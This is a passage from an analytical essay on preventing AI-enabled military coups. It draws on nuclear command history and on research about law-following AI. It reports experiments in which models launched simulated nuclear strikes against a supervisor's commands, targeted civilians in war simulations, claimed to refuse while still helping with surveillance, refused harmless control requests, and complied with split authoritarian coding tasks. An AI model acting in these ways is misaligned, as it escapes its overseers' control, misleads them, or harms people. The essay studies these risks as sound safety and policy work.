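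Systems from different suppliers may also be less independent than they appear. If all three fleets check orders against one headquarters' list of authorised keys, whoever controls the list controls all of them. Davidson and colleagues describe a less obvious link, in which AI systems that design weapons in a hurry may reuse the same software in most of them. A few flaws in that software could then expose most of the force to a single attacker.

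In his AXRP interview, Davidson suggests putting AI systems from two companies in the same robot. One would control the robot, the other could shut it down, and each would audit the other for hidden loyalties. If a plotter has an independent one-in-ten chance of capturing each system, he has a 1 per cent chance of capturing both and commanding the robot, but a 19 per cent chance of capturing at least one, which is enough to stop it. Davidson and colleagues note that a head of state might be able to block military AI from intervening even if he couldn't make it fight for him. Blocking it may be enough for a plotter who has a few loyal troops.

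Human units are a better obstacle because the plotter can't win them over with a software update. He has to recruit them separately and risk exposure each time. But they can stop him only if they can act without the machines. A loyal brigade may be unable to leave its barracks if its trucks and radios depend on captured software.

A plotter could also deceive its officers. In one scenario from Davidson and colleagues, plotters hack an AI adviser that most military personnel rely on, so that it tells everyone at once that the coup has broad military support and is already over. This could work better than seizing the radio station, because each officer trusts the adviser and knows that his colleagues are consulting it too, so he can guess what they have heard. Human units provide an independent check only if they also have independent sources of information.

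### What restrains custodians besides loyalty

A custodian with no loyalty may still refuse to help a plotter because he expects someone to notice. Raising an alarm takes far fewer honest people than blocking an order. Under a five-of-nine rule, five key-holders must refuse to block an order, but if nine watchers are automatically notified of every change to a safeguard, one honest watcher is enough to raise the alarm. If each watcher has an independent one-in-ten chance of being corruptible, the chance that all nine would stay silent is one in a billion. Real watchers are never so independent, and the Ronin case shows that everyone can be inattentive at once.

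Watchers can't use the force themselves, so a plotter who captures them can only stop them from raising the alarm, and he has to capture every one. This distinguishes them from the custodians of the force, although sceptics might object that watchers are just more custodians to capture.

Key-holders can also raise the alarm. A plotter doesn't know which of the nine are corruptible. If every honest key-holder would report him, he succeeds only if the first five he approaches are all corruptible, and the chance of that is one in 100,000. If an administrator can replace the lock alone, he needs only that one person to be corruptible.

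Stix and colleagues recommend that AI companies limit which employees may use their most advanced models, have a board and a dedicated team supervise the company's own use of them, and make disclosures to selected government agencies. They also examined more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts from the United States and the European Union, and found that in most of them "deploy" could be read broadly enough to cover a company's internal use. Regulators might therefore be able to reach some of these companies without entirely new laws.

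An alarm does little good if the change has already taken effect. A compulsory thirty-day wait before any change to the keys or constraints would give watchers time to object and a court time to rule. But urgent security repairs can't wait that long, and if they were exempt, a plotter would describe his change as a repair. One compromise is to let custodians tighten the rules immediately but make them wait before loosening any. Telling the two apart is easy when someone adds a name to a list of authorised commanders, but hard when someone retrains a model.

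Davidson and colleagues also argue that a leader often can't remove safeguards by himself. A government can't rewrite the terms of service for AI that it buys on its own. Rules on transparency and shared decisions benefit other powerful people, who have a reason to resist if he tries to scrap those rules. A safeguard that costs little money and barely reduces speed also gives him fewer excuses to remove it. The point about contracts is probably the weakest, since a government that dislikes one company's terms can look for another supplier.

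Davidson and colleagues expect a safeguard to deter opportunists even where a leader could remove it. They think someone who seizes power will most plausibly have started with more modest aims. He might consider a coup only after an unrestricted AI adviser had pointed out that it was the best way to get what he wanted and had drawn up a plan that let him deny serious wrongdoing. They think removing such easy opportunities could prevent most coup attempts.

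Suppose ten leaders would each succeed in a coup if their forces had no safeguards. Eight are opportunists who give up at any serious barrier, and two are determined and get past it half the time. On average, one coup then succeeds instead of ten, even though the barrier is unreliable against determined leaders. Nobody knows the true proportions, and Davidson and colleagues make no claim about how common such leaders are. The reply also barely weakens the capture argument, which is mainly about leaders like the two determined ones.

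People with no thought of a coup may also remove safeguards. Davidson and colleagues cite the US Senate filibuster as an example of restraint. It lets a minority block most legislation, and it has lasted a long time even though a simple majority could abolish it. But senators abolished it for most nominations in 2013 and for Supreme Court nominees in 2017, each time to confirm particular people. The safeguards on a drone fleet could disappear in the same way, one exemption at a time, leaving the force open to an opportunist.

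Senators have kept what remains of the filibuster partly because every majority expects to be a minority again. Davidson and colleagues hope for similar restraint with military AI. Leaders who don't know who will control the machines in ten years have a reason to protect everyone from whoever does. This restraint depends on what powerful people expect of one another, so it is more like a culture than a technical safeguard.

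### Capturing a culture through promotions

Defenders of technical safeguards can reply that if the possibility of capture rules out relying on keys and software, it should also rule out relying on soldiers, because a loyal military culture can be captured too. Ministers choose generals, senior officers sit on promotion boards, and instructors decide what cadets learn about the constitution. Whoever controls promotions for long enough can fill an army with people who will obey him, and rulers have often used purges to speed this up.

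The usual answer is that capturing a culture is slower and more visible than capturing the safeguards. A minister who could fill a tenth of the officer posts each year would need five years to fill half, and his party might lose an election in the meantime. Firing generals makes the news, and they can talk to reporters afterwards. A new list of authorised keys might take effect in seconds, with only two or three people knowing.

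This answer is broadly right, but it exaggerates how long a plotter has to wait. In Chile, the army's loyal commander resigned less than three weeks before the army overthrew the government. A plotter doesn't have to replace half the officers if he can replace the few whose behaviour the others watch.

Visibility also does not guarantee that anyone will stop him. In his AXRP interview, Davidson describes how heads of state gradually fill courts and legislatures with loyalists, and gives Venezuela as the best example. It was a fairly healthy democracy for decades from the mid-twentieth century, but by 2020 most observers considered it authoritarian. Davidson thinks mature democracies have recently looked much less robust against this kind of takeover than against military coups.

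A stronger reason to think a human army is harder to capture is that replacing its leaders still leaves thousands of people who can refuse. A pliable general has to send his orders through the existing colonels, captains and drivers. A president who appoints a pliable administrator able to change the machines alone may need nobody else's consent. But if someone catches the change in time, technicians can reinstall an unaltered copy of the software within hours, whereas an army that has lost its best officers may take a generation to rebuild.

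Engineers could also make the software as slow to change as an officer corps. If a change to the drones' constraints could reach only a twentieth of the fleet each month, changing the whole fleet would take twenty months, and outsiders could test each batch before the next one followed. But in a fleet of 10,000, a twentieth is 500 drones, enough to seize the capital in the earlier example, so the first batches would have to be smaller or stationed far from the capital. The update schedule would also need as much protection as the keys, since anyone who could speed it up could change the whole fleet at once.

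## Nuclear launch codes as a test of keys against culture

Nuclear command is the longest trial of technical safeguards on soldiers. The United States began fitting coded locks to its nuclear weapons in the early 1960s. The British navy, which faced the same enemy and also used American-made missiles, never adopted the locks and relied instead on its officers' discipline.

### Always and never

A government wants its nuclear weapons to work whenever it orders their use, even if a surprise attack has destroyed the capital. It also wants them never to explode by accident or without a proper order. Feaver named this the always/never dilemma. His testimony to a Senate committee, *Use of Nuclear Weapons Authority* (2017), explains that measures that help with one aim tend to harm the other. If a president lets more officers fire, an enemy gains less by killing him, but more people could fire without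 permission. If engineers add a lock, fewer people can misuse the weapon, but a lost code might leave the country unable to respond to an attack.

In *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), his history of American nuclear command, Feaver distinguished two ways of handling the dilemma. Under assertive control, civilians limit what soldiers can do, for instance by keeping the codes or even the weapons. Under delegative control, civilians give soldiers the means to fire and trust them to wait for the order. The United States has used both. In the late 1940s the civilian Atomic Energy Commission kept the weapons, but by the end of the 1950s the armed forces held most of them.

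President Eisenhower also authorised some commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons if an attack left no time for a presidential decision. Feaver and Geers write in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit* that up to seven senior commanders had such authority between his administration and Gerald Ford's. In 1957 one of them, General Curtis LeMay of Strategic Air Command, told a presidential commission that if he saw Soviet aircraft massing for an attack he would destroy them on the ground. LeMay was interpreting his authority broadly, since a general with time to watch aircraft gather would usually have time to telephone the president.

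Advance authority to launch nuclear weapons is meant for when officers can't reach anyone who has the code, so it can't work if the weapons stay locked without that code. Feaver and Geers point out that a commander with this authority will inevitably be able to make an unauthorised order look authorised to everyone below him, so safety depends on his integrity. Designers of keys for an automated force face the same choice, because an enemy could kill or cut off the key-holders. They must either accept that the force could then be unable to act or trust some commanders with the means to act alone.

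### Locks, pairs and screening

In 1960, members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy found that only one 18-year-old sentry with a carbine protected some American nuclear weapons in Europe from theft or misuse. *Nuclear Weapons Security Crises* (Sokolski and Tertrais, 2013) traces the introduction of permissive action links to this discovery. These are coded locks, in or attached to nuclear weapons, that prevent anyone from arming or launching them without the right code.

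The first permissive action links were little more than combination locks. About half of the American arsenal in Europe still had four-digit locks in the early 1980s. A thief who could try a combination every ten seconds would get through all 10,000 in about 28 hours, so these locks mainly gave guards time to arrive. Engineers later added devices that wreck the warhead if someone tampers with it, and encrypted information the warhead needs to detonate properly, so removing the lock from these designs doesn't yield a working bomb.

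The armed forces also used people to check one another. Under the two-person rule, nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon or its controls, and each person must know the work well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. The Personnel Reliability Program screens people for this work. Commanders and doctors look for drinking, drug use, mental illness and other signs of unreliability, and keep looking for as long as the person holds the job. In the mid-1970s the programme covered more than 100,000 people and removed about 5,000 of them a year.

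The American system therefore combines locks with a carefully supervised culture. Feaver ranks hardware, such as the locks, below what he calls software, the rules about who has the codes and who may pass them on. He ranks both below "wetware", the people who apply the rules and the relations between soldiers and politicians.

### Eight zeros

The best-known failure of an American nuclear lock was a failure of Feaver's "software". Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer who later founded the disarmament movement Global Zero, alleged in 2004 that the Air Force had set the unlocking code for its Minuteman missiles to 00000000 because it worried more about delays to a real launch than about an unauthorised one. If he was right, the Air Force installed the locks as ordered but made them useless.

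Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) reported that the Air Force told Congress it had never used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman. Blair (2015) replied by citing the Air Force's technical manuals. According to the manual in force in June 1973, the code switches would be at eight zeros "under normal conditions". That wording allows for a different code in wartime, but the launch checklist had no step for entering one. A crew member turned a switch beside the zeros. Unlock codes first appeared in the checklist in the March 1978 manual, after Strategic Air Command had replaced the panels.

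Strategic Air Command's official history for 1977, which Blair also quotes, is even harder to reconcile with the spirit of the denial. It records that the command needed to end the launch centres' "independent launch capability" by removing the code from them. Until then, the crews had everything they needed to launch. It makes little difference whether the code was eight zeros or something harder to guess if the crews it was supposed to restrain could read it off their own panel.

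According to HuffPost, the National Museum of the US Air Force stressed that crews also had to turn keys, open locked safes and verify codes to launch. These safeguards made a launch much harder for an intruder or a single rogue officer. But the phrase "independent launch capability" implies that the crews could get past them too. A launch normally took key turns in two launch centres, each with two officers, so the smallest group that could carry one out was probably four, provided that no other crew noticed in time to cancel it.

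Strategic Air Command made the change in 1977 as part of a plan to save money. It wanted to employ fewer crews, who would work more frequent shifts, so it decided to let one officer nap while the other stayed awake. That would break the two-person rule, and the new code was meant to compensate. Blair says crews had already been sleeping on duty for years and the Air Force had ignored it. If so, both the lock and the human check had been weaker than the country's leaders believed, and the change strengthened only the lock.

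Feaver describes a "paradox of control" that fits this history. The more superiors restrict their subordinates at the risk of leaving them unable to do their jobs, the more reason subordinates have to get around the restrictions. Superiors may then not know how their own system works. The officers who disabled the Minuteman locks most likely thought they were keeping the deterrent credible, and they were not plotting anything.

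Today's crews can't enable a Minuteman by themselves. According to Air Force Global Strike Command, the National Security Agency and US Strategic Command supply the codes, and the two crew members must then cast what it calls a launch vote.

### Britain's officers

In November 2007 the BBC's *Newsnight* reported that British submarine commanders could, in theory, launch nuclear missiles without a code from the prime minister, and that until 1998 the air force had armed some of its bombs with a key like the one for a bicycle lock. Britain had deliberately chosen not to use permissive action links. The government's chief scientific adviser, Solly Zuckerman, pressed for them in 1966, but the navy answered that it would be "invidious" to suggest that its senior officers might defy clear orders.

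That reply is easy to criticize, because a lock is meant for the rare officer who can't be trusted. *United Kingdom* (Gower, 2019), an account of British nuclear command by a retired rear admiral, gives a better argument for leaving locks off British submarines. Britain is small, and one massive attack could destroy both its government and the transmitters that would send a firing order. If a submarine needed a code from London, such an attack would leave it unable to fire. Each prime minister therefore writes a sealed letter to the captain of every missile submarine, saying what to do if Britain has been destroyed. The submarine carries everything needed to follow those instructions, so it can't have a lock that opens only from outside.

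The captain must decide for himself whether it is time to open the prime minister's letter. He must first complete a long series of checks, reportedly including whether BBC Radio 4's *Today* programme has been off the air for several days. Arms Control Wonk's *MAD nukes and Englishmen* (2007) repeats a veteran planner's list of four possible instructions: join the Americans, sail to Australia, retaliate or use his own judgement. The post adds that senior naval figures think a captain might use his own judgement even if the letter told him to retaliate. The navy's reliance on culture makes it possible for him to refuse the prime minister's last order.

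Britain's safeguards consist of people. Gower writes that two authenticated operators handle the prime minister's order at every stage. On the submarine, two officers, neither of them the captain, check and decode it. According to AFP's *Britain defends nuclear safeguards after BBC report* (2007), the defence ministry responded to the BBC by saying that coded locks were "not relevant", because a launch needs a coordinated effort by key individuals from a crew of 150. The ministry didn't say how many individuals were key. Crew members such as cooks can't veto a launch, so the smallest group able to carry one out is certainly much smaller than 150. The crew are also easier to deceive than soldiers on land, because a submarine on patrol avoids transmitting, so nobody on board can call London to check whether the war is real.

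The United States was more like Britain in this respect than it seems. According to Sokolski and Tertrais, American submarine commanders were technically able to launch without any outside input until the early 1990s. For about thirty years, therefore, the United States locked many of its other weapons while trusting its submarine crews much as Britain did.

Neither Britain nor America has had an unauthorised nuclear launch. Britain has kept a missile submarine on patrol continuously since 1969. By the rule of thumb used for democracies without coups, about 57 years without a failure shows only, with 95 per cent confidence, that the annual risk is below about 5 per cent. America's larger fleet adds many more years of experience, but no submarine captain has had an obvious reason to start a nuclear war for his own benefit. Because almost no officer wants to launch without orders, the record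 is weak evidence about coups.

### A bomb in the desert

In a political crisis, someone may want to control a nuclear weapon without wanting to fire it. When the French generals began their putsch in Algiers in April 1961, a nuclear device was waiting to be tested at Reggan, in the Algerian Sahara. General Jean Thiry commanded the test. The rebel leader, Maurice Challe, was also an air force general and knew him well. According to the physicist Yves Rocard, Challe telephoned Thiry and asked him to keep his "little bomb" for the rebels instead of detonating it, because it would always be useful.

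The test had been due on or after 1 May, but on the first day of the putsch President de Gaulle moved to bring it forward because he wanted the bomb gone. Sokolski and Tertrais show that Thiry hesitated. Some witnesses thought he sided with the rebels for a day, while others say he was only vague with Challe. He may have used a poor weather forecast as an excuse to wait and see who was winning, as undecided officers do in most coups. Several armoured units at the base sympathised more or less openly with the putsch, so the base commander kept them out in the desert heat on the pretext of an exercise. On the eve of the test, a heavily guarded but empty convoy set off for the firing tower, while an engineer drove the bomb's core there in his Citroën 2CV.

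Thiry's team detonated the device at 6:05 a.m. on 25 April, not knowing that the generals in Algiers had given up about four hours earlier. The explosion yielded roughly one kiloton instead of the planned 6 to 18, probably because of hasty preparation.

Accounts differ on how much danger there was. The terrorism expert Brian Jenkins once dismissed the story as bunk, according to Sokolski and Tertrais, though RAND's *A New Book from Brian Michael Jenkins* (2013) allows that the generals "conceivably" might have ended up with the device. They could hardly have used it against Paris, but the director of the technical team feared they would use it to bargain.

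A coded lock would have helped here. If the code had been in Paris, Challe would have gained little by winning over Thiry, and the government could have waited for the putsch to collapse. Instead, the outcome depended on one wavering general and a few scientists who urged him on. But a lock helps only while whoever holds the weapon lacks the time and skill to remove it. After the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine commissioned a study of how to bypass the launch codes of the Soviet missiles on its territory.

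### Three briefcases in Moscow

In August 1991, the Soviet Union's top-level nuclear keys were three briefcases, known as Chegets, which linked the president, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff to the nuclear command system. Coup plotters took President Mikhail Gorbachev's briefcase when they detained him, and the defence minister, Dmitry Yazov, was one of the coup's leaders. At some point the plotters had all three briefcases, according to an account that Sokolski and Tertrais cite.

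Experts disagree about whether a launch required all three officials or only one. Even a rule requiring all three would have offered no protection that week, because the people who were supposed to check the president included some who wanted to remove him.

The chiefs of the three strategic services then decided to cut the plotters off from the command system. General Yuri Maksimov, who commanded the missile forces, also recalled mobile missiles to their bases, allegedly to reassure Washington. The keys could not stop the plotters, who had captured them, but the commanders did so by disobeying. However, the commanders had a strong interest in telling the story this way after the coup failed. The analyst Peter Pry explains the missiles' return less flatteringly, saying that commanders wanted their crews where they could supervise them directly.

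Holding a Cheget still mattered in Russian politics. When President Boris Yeltsin had a heart attack in November 1995, his head of security, General Alexander Korzhakov, illegally took the briefcase from him and reportedly said that whoever had the button had the power.

### When officers fear their own president

The American locks make sure that nobody fires nuclear weapons without the president's order, but they don't restrain the president himself. The "never" in the always/never dilemma means never without proper authority, and in the United States that authority belongs to the president. CSIS's *Nuclear Command and Civilian Control* notes that only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. Twice, senior people worried enough about a president to improvise a check of their own.

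The first was in August 1974, when the Watergate scandal was about to end Richard Nixon's presidency. James Schlesinger, the defence secretary, thought Nixon was unstable. He reportedly told commanders to check with him or with the secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, before carrying out a nuclear order from the White House, which would have given the two men a veto with no basis in law. Press reports later that month described a milder precaution, in which Schlesinger and the military chiefs protected the normal chain of command by watching for any order that bypassed it. No written instruction appears to have come to light.

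The second case involved General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. He called his Chinese counterpart, General Li Zuocheng, on 30 October 2020 and again on 8 January 2021, two days after President Trump's supporters stormed the Capitol. Bob Woodward and Robert Costa, who disclosed the calls in *Peril* (2021), write that Milley assured Li that the United States was not about to attack, because American intelligence suggested that China feared an attack. On the day of the second call, the speaker of the House, Nancy Pelosi, asked Milley what would stop an unstable president from ordering a nuclear strike. Milley then gathered the senior officers of the Pentagon's command centre, reviewed the launch procedure, told them that he had to be part of it, and asked each to confirm that they understood.

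This is nearly the reverse of a plotter's trick of telling assembled commanders that they have all agreed to his coup. Every officer in the room heard the others promise to follow the procedure. If an order had come that night without Milley's involvement, each would have known that anyone who questioned it would not be alone.

Milley told the Senate in September 2021 that he had coordinated the calls with the defence secretaries' staffs and had never tried to insert himself into the chain of command. He said his duty was to make sure the president was fully informed. Christopher Miller, the acting defence secretary in January 2021, denied authorising the second call, and Trump accused Milley of treason. The critics had a serious point, because if Milley's officers had refused to act without him, an adviser with no power of command would have gained a veto over an elected president. No order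 came, so nobody knows whether they would have refused.

Both episodes are weak evidence that culture can stop a president, but they show where such a check would have to come from. Blair, whom Sokolski and Tertrais quote, thought no safeguards could reliably guard against "misbehavior at the very apex of government". But in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, Blair (2018) called for major changes to constrain a president who wanted to use nuclear weapons first without apparent cause. Feaver lists options such as having other cabinet officials certify a launch order or requiring the president to consult Congress in certain situations. He warns that they raise hard constitutional questions, and that people in the system may find ways around hardware changes.

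He also asks whether officers who receive a correctly authenticated order would recognise it as legal, given how strongly their training teaches them to refuse illegal ones. Neither a permissive action link nor a digital signature can help them judge whether an order is legal.

### From missiles to drones

The Minuteman story should worry anyone who plans to control an automated force with keys, because soldiers will use drones far more often than missile crews launch missiles. Suppose one code in a hundred arrives late. A missile crew that practises with codes twice a month would get a late one about every four years, while a drone unit that needed codes ten times a day would get one every ten days. The unit's officers would have a better excuse for wanting a standing code than Strategic Air Command did, and they would soon ask for one.

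Requiring codes only for movements of armed machines in the capital would reduce that pressure, but deciding which orders need a code is harder than it is for nuclear weapons. A nuclear launch order is a single kind of order, and Blair remarks that it is short enough to fit in a tweet. A launch also can't be split into harmless steps. An army gives thousands of different orders, and a plotter can divide an illegal operation into pieces that look routine.

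Nuclear warheads also change slowly. Engineers can build a lock deep into one and leave it there for years, and an attacker generally needs physical access to remove it. Drones need frequent software updates to keep up with an enemy's jamming, so their custodians would have many more chances to alter a lock. A government can account for each weapon in an arsenal the size of Britain's, which had fewer than 160 warheads in 2007, but it could not do the same for millions of cheap drones.

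The biggest difference between nuclear weapons and an automated force is how useful they would be to someone plotting a coup. A plotter can threaten people with a nuclear warhead, as French officials feared in 1961, but he can't use it to guard a television station or keep legislators out of their chamber, as he could with drones. The locks on nuclear weapons have therefore had to protect against careless officers, possible thieves and a few confused days of political crisis, but there have been hardly any determined attempts to open them by people who would have gained control of a country by doing so. Plotters would be tempted to break the locks on an automated force for as long as the force existed.

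Nuclear locks have also never had to work without soldiers around them. Feaver told the senators that removing people from the launch sequence had been technically possible for decades, but that every generation of leaders had considered it extremely foolhardy. He accepted that people add risks, but thought they also give a country a chance to catch mistakes. Automating an army removes much of this human element, so nuclear history offers no example of relying on locks alone.

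Personnel screening would be easier to transfer. A government that once had to watch 100,000 people could examine a few dozen custodians much more closely. But whoever runs the screening can also use it to remove a custodian who might refuse an order. In January 2025 Hegseth revoked Milley's security clearance. Milley had already retired, but an active custodian who lost his clearance would also lose his key.

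## Whether machines that refuse unlawful orders can be sturdier than soldiers

Nuclear locks and digital signatures check who gave an order. A constrained AI could also check whether the order is lawful, a job that has so far belonged to soldiers and their lawyers. The strongest case for trusting it with that job runs as follows:

1. Soldiers who obey unlawful orders mostly do so out of fear, ambition, loyalty to their own group or a wish to be on the winning side.
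2. A constrained AI has no life to protect, no career and no tribe, and it gains nothing by joining the winners.
3. Engineers can test it in thousands of staged coups before anyone gives it a weapon.
4. Every copy of the model refuses the same orders as the copy they tested.
5. A force of such machines can therefore hold firm where soldiers would waver.

Coup history supports the first premise. The officers in Ghana and Algiers who waited to see which side was winning were considering their own futures as well as the constitution. *Leverage through complicity* asks whether American officials who receive an illegal order might give in because someone has leverage over them or can offer them a pardon. Neither blackmail nor the offer of a pardon works on a drone.

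When General Xu Qinxian refused to march on Beijing in 1989, his superiors replaced him. Replacing a drone that refuses an order would not help if copies of the same model behave alike, because the new copy would also refuse.

Machines are also easier to test than soldiers. If a model refuses to join any of 3,000 varied staged coups, its failure rate is below one in a thousand with 95 per cent confidence, by the rule of thumb used earlier for democracies. No army could run even one such test on its soldiers. If they knew it was an exercise, their behaviour would prove little, and if they didn't, the test would be dangerously close to a real coup. But the model's failure rate applies only to coups that resemble the staged ones, and only if the model doesn't behave differently when it can tell it is being tested.

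In the late 2000s the American roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", software that would stop a robot from firing when the shot would break the laws of war. He argued that robots might behave better than soldiers because they need not shoot out of fear or anger. Arkin was thinking about war crimes, not coups. Programmers would also have had to translate the law into formal rules for his governor.

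### Law-following AI and AI henchmen

*Law-Following AI*, a 2025 Fordham Law Review article by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, argues that AI agents in high-stakes work, especially in government, should be loyal to the people they serve only within the law. Such an agent would refuse to commit a crime or violate the constitution even if its superior told it to. It would not have to obey every law. O'Keefe and colleagues care most about the central parts of constitutional, criminal and tort law, and they are open to letting an agent take some legal risks.

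O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, think language models have removed the need to translate each law into code. A model can read a statute, look up recent cases and ask a lawyer about a hard one. The law would still have to change, because it currently imposes duties only on persons. They compare saying that AI should follow the law today with saying that cows should. They want the law to give AI agents duties without giving them any rights.

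O'Keefe and colleagues contrast law-following AI with "AI henchmen". A henchman is just as loyal to its principal, but it obeys the law only to keep him out of trouble. They compare it to a drug smuggler who carefully obeys the traffic laws so that the police won't stop his car. A henchman and a law-following AI will therefore behave alike whenever breaking the law would do the principal more harm than good, so a test can tell them apart only when he would gain from breaking it.

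AI henchmen could be worse than human ones. They would not betray their principal for a lighter sentence, and their owner could erase their memories. O'Keefe and colleagues expect demand for them because every legal constraint makes the buyer's goals harder to achieve.

In *Trump v. United States* (2024), the US Supreme Court gave presidents absolute immunity from prosecution for acts within their exclusive constitutional powers. Justice Sonia Sotomayor warned in her dissent that this would protect a president who ordered Seal Team Six, a navy commando unit, to assassinate a political rival. Other lawyers dispute her reading, but either way the commandos would have a legal duty to refuse and could go to prison for murder if they obeyed. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan ask what would happen if the team consisted of AI agents, which nobody can imprison. Agents trained only to be loyal might carry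 out the order.

O'Keefe and colleagues describe a scenario set in 2032. President Palmer is losing to Senator Stephens in the polls but would beat his running mate. Through an AI adviser, she secretly orders "Cyber SEAL Team Six", a group of AI agents that specialises in dangerous cyber operations, to kill Stephens. If the adviser and the agents all obey illegal orders, she can have him killed without any other person's help. If they follow the law, she has to find human accomplices, as presidents would today.

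### How current models respond

Models do best when a request is plainly unlawful. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) reports experiments in which eight leading models of the time received 322 prompts designed to make them violate the law of war, for instance by giving advice on targeting civilians. Most models refused more than 90 per cent of the prompts, and the best refused over 98 per cent. But the requests were undisguised, and the article warns that the refusals are fragile.

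In *The Dictatorship Eval* (March 2026), Hall tested five models on 138 scenarios drawn from the methods of past authoritarians, such as mass surveillance and disinformation. He varied the difficulty over six levels, starting with direct requests. Other AI models scored each response from 1 to 5, and a score of 4 or 5 counted as resistance. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most. Grok 4 complied with half of the direct requests and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80 per cent. Claude and GPT-5.4 also resisted when the request was spread over several turns of conversation, while DeepSeek complied every time. Hall had not yet compared the AI models' scores with human ones.

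*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models, half of them American and half Chinese, on 576 requests from users who wanted to gain power, reduce someone else's, or take someone else's for themselves. The models refused 23.6 per cent of the last kind, which the paper calls power grabs. They refused 13.8 per cent of power grabs against an individual and 41.3 per cent of those against a whole society.

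These rates are hard to compare with Hall's best results, which look much better, because the two tests used different kinds of request. The PowerBench requests involved no illegal methods, and a law-following AI could properly help with many of them, such as one from someone who wants a licence that a competitor holds. Martorell and colleagues also recorded only the first answer and switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning. In a preliminary check on eight models, reasoning made refusals rarer.

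The models also refused 20.3 per cent of a control set of requests, such as those for dark fiction, that shifted nobody's power but that a cautious assistant might decline. The models that refused the most power grabs also tended to refuse the most control requests. A high refusal rate may therefore reflect general caution more than an understanding of who may lawfully hold power.

A machine can also say it refuses and still help. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026), a small exploratory study, describes a chatbot that declined to help suppress dissidents and then explained how a system for watching protests would work. A test of an armed machine should measure where it goes and whether it fires, regardless of what it tells its commander.

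Models behave much less lawfully in simulated wars than the refusal rates suggest. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), off-the-shelf models acted as agents in a simulated conflict over many turns. Every model targeted civilian objects, with breach rates between 16.7 and 66.7 per cent. *WARBENCH* (2026), which used 136 scenarios, found no connection between how often a model refused military prompts and how well it followed the law of war when it took part. The commercial models refused every scenario linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, probably because their filters react to the topic. Such a filter would not stop a coup order that avoided sensitive subjects.

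A machine without fear or ambition may still disobey lawful orders. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) cites an experiment in which some of the 12 models tested launched simulated nuclear strikes contrary to a supervisor's commands. Machines built to disobey unlawful orders must also be unable to start fighting on their own.

None of these experiments put a model in charge of armed machines and ordered it to join a coup. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) came closer by including military coups among eight kinds of authoritarian request. But its comparison of American and Chinese models pools coups with other abuses, and the models were only answering requests for help. The evidence so far shows that some models reliably refuse when a person openly asks for help with repression.

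### Orders that are hard to judge

A coup order may be much less openly unlawful than that. The hardest cases for a law-following machine are those where it is unclear what the law requires, what the facts are, or who the lawful commander is, and most of these cases are hard for soldiers too.

In December 2010 two men were sworn in as president of Côte d'Ivoire. The electoral commission had declared Alassane Ouattara the winner of the election, but the Constitutional Council, headed by an ally of the incumbent, Laurent Gbagbo, annulled votes in the north and declared Gbagbo the winner. A machine that deferred to the country's highest constitutional body would have served Gbagbo, although the United Nations recognised Ouattara. Soldiers did not solve the problem either, as armed men fought on both sides and about 3,000 people died before Ouattara's forces captured Gbagbo in April 2011.

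The best rule for machines in such a dispute is probably to keep guarding the borders and refuse domestic orders from either claimant. That prevents the machines from settling an election by force, but the claimant who already occupies the palace still benefits from the delay.

An emergency decree that no court has reviewed poses a different problem, because it may turn out to be valid. South Korea's Constitutional Court ruled on President Yoon's martial law four months after he declared it. American soldiers presume their orders are lawful. Machines with the same presumption would carry out almost any decree, while machines that presumed orders unlawful would be useless in a real emergency.

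O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan leave open how an agent should act when the law is uncertain. One way is to compare the harm from each kind of mistake. Suppose that obeying an unlawful order to seal off parliament would do 20 times as much harm as refusing a lawful one. The machine should then refuse if the chance that the order is unlawful is above 1 in 21, or about 5 per cent. For an order to shoot down an incoming missile, refusing wrongly might do 20 times as much harm as obeying wrongly, so the machine should obey unless it is at least 95 per cent sure that the order is unlawful. Designers would have to fix these ratios in advance. If the machine estimated the harm when the order arrived, a president could get it to obey by exaggerating the danger.

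A machine could also refuse one part of a decree without judging the rest. South Korea's constitution allows martial law to restrict the press, public assembly and the powers of the executive and the courts, but it doesn't mention the powers of the legislature. Under the martial law decree of December 2024, machines could have patrolled Seoul but refused to keep lawmakers out of the National Assembly, without having to decide whether the emergency was real.

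A president might reply that interpreting the law for the executive branch is his job. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan think there are good arguments against this objection, but they want a much firmer answer before Congress requires law-following AI. If the machines had to accept the president's interpretation, they would be little better than machines that obey every order, because he could declare any order lawful.

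A plotter who expects the machines to refuse can split an unlawful operation into innocent parts. One group of drones closes a road, another guards a power station, and a third checks papers at a bridge. Hall's hardest tests partly resembled this. He gave the models ordinary programming jobs inside software whose authoritarian purpose was obvious from the surrounding code. GPT-5.4 fixed a bug in a database that scored citizens' behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6 added record-keeping to a program that gave worse answers to a company's critics. All five models complied almost every time, including the two that had resisted every direct request. Claude sometimes raised a concern while doing the work, and in one rare case it refused to improve code for identifying dissidents.

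Better attention to context would help, but split orders would still pose a legal problem. Many crimes, including conspiracy, require knowledge or intent, so a drone that closes a road without information about the plot may not be breaking the law. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan list how to treat such crimes as an open question.

The most promising reply is to check the operation as a whole. Software with access to every order in the capital might detect that carrying them all out would surround parliament, and do so sooner than a captain who knows only the orders for his own bridge. But armies deliberately limit who can see their orders, and a plotter would try to take over any system that had access to them all, or cut off its access.

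Critics of machine judgement often object that AI lacks context, which matters when a report of an attack may be false. Suppose a report of an attack on parliament is equally likely to be true or to be a pretext for a self-coup. If a separate sensor detects gunfire in nine out of ten real attacks and one out of ten fake ones, then detecting gunfire raises the chance that the attack is real from 50 to 90 per cent. If the plotters can also fake the sensor reading, the chance falls back to about 50 per cent.

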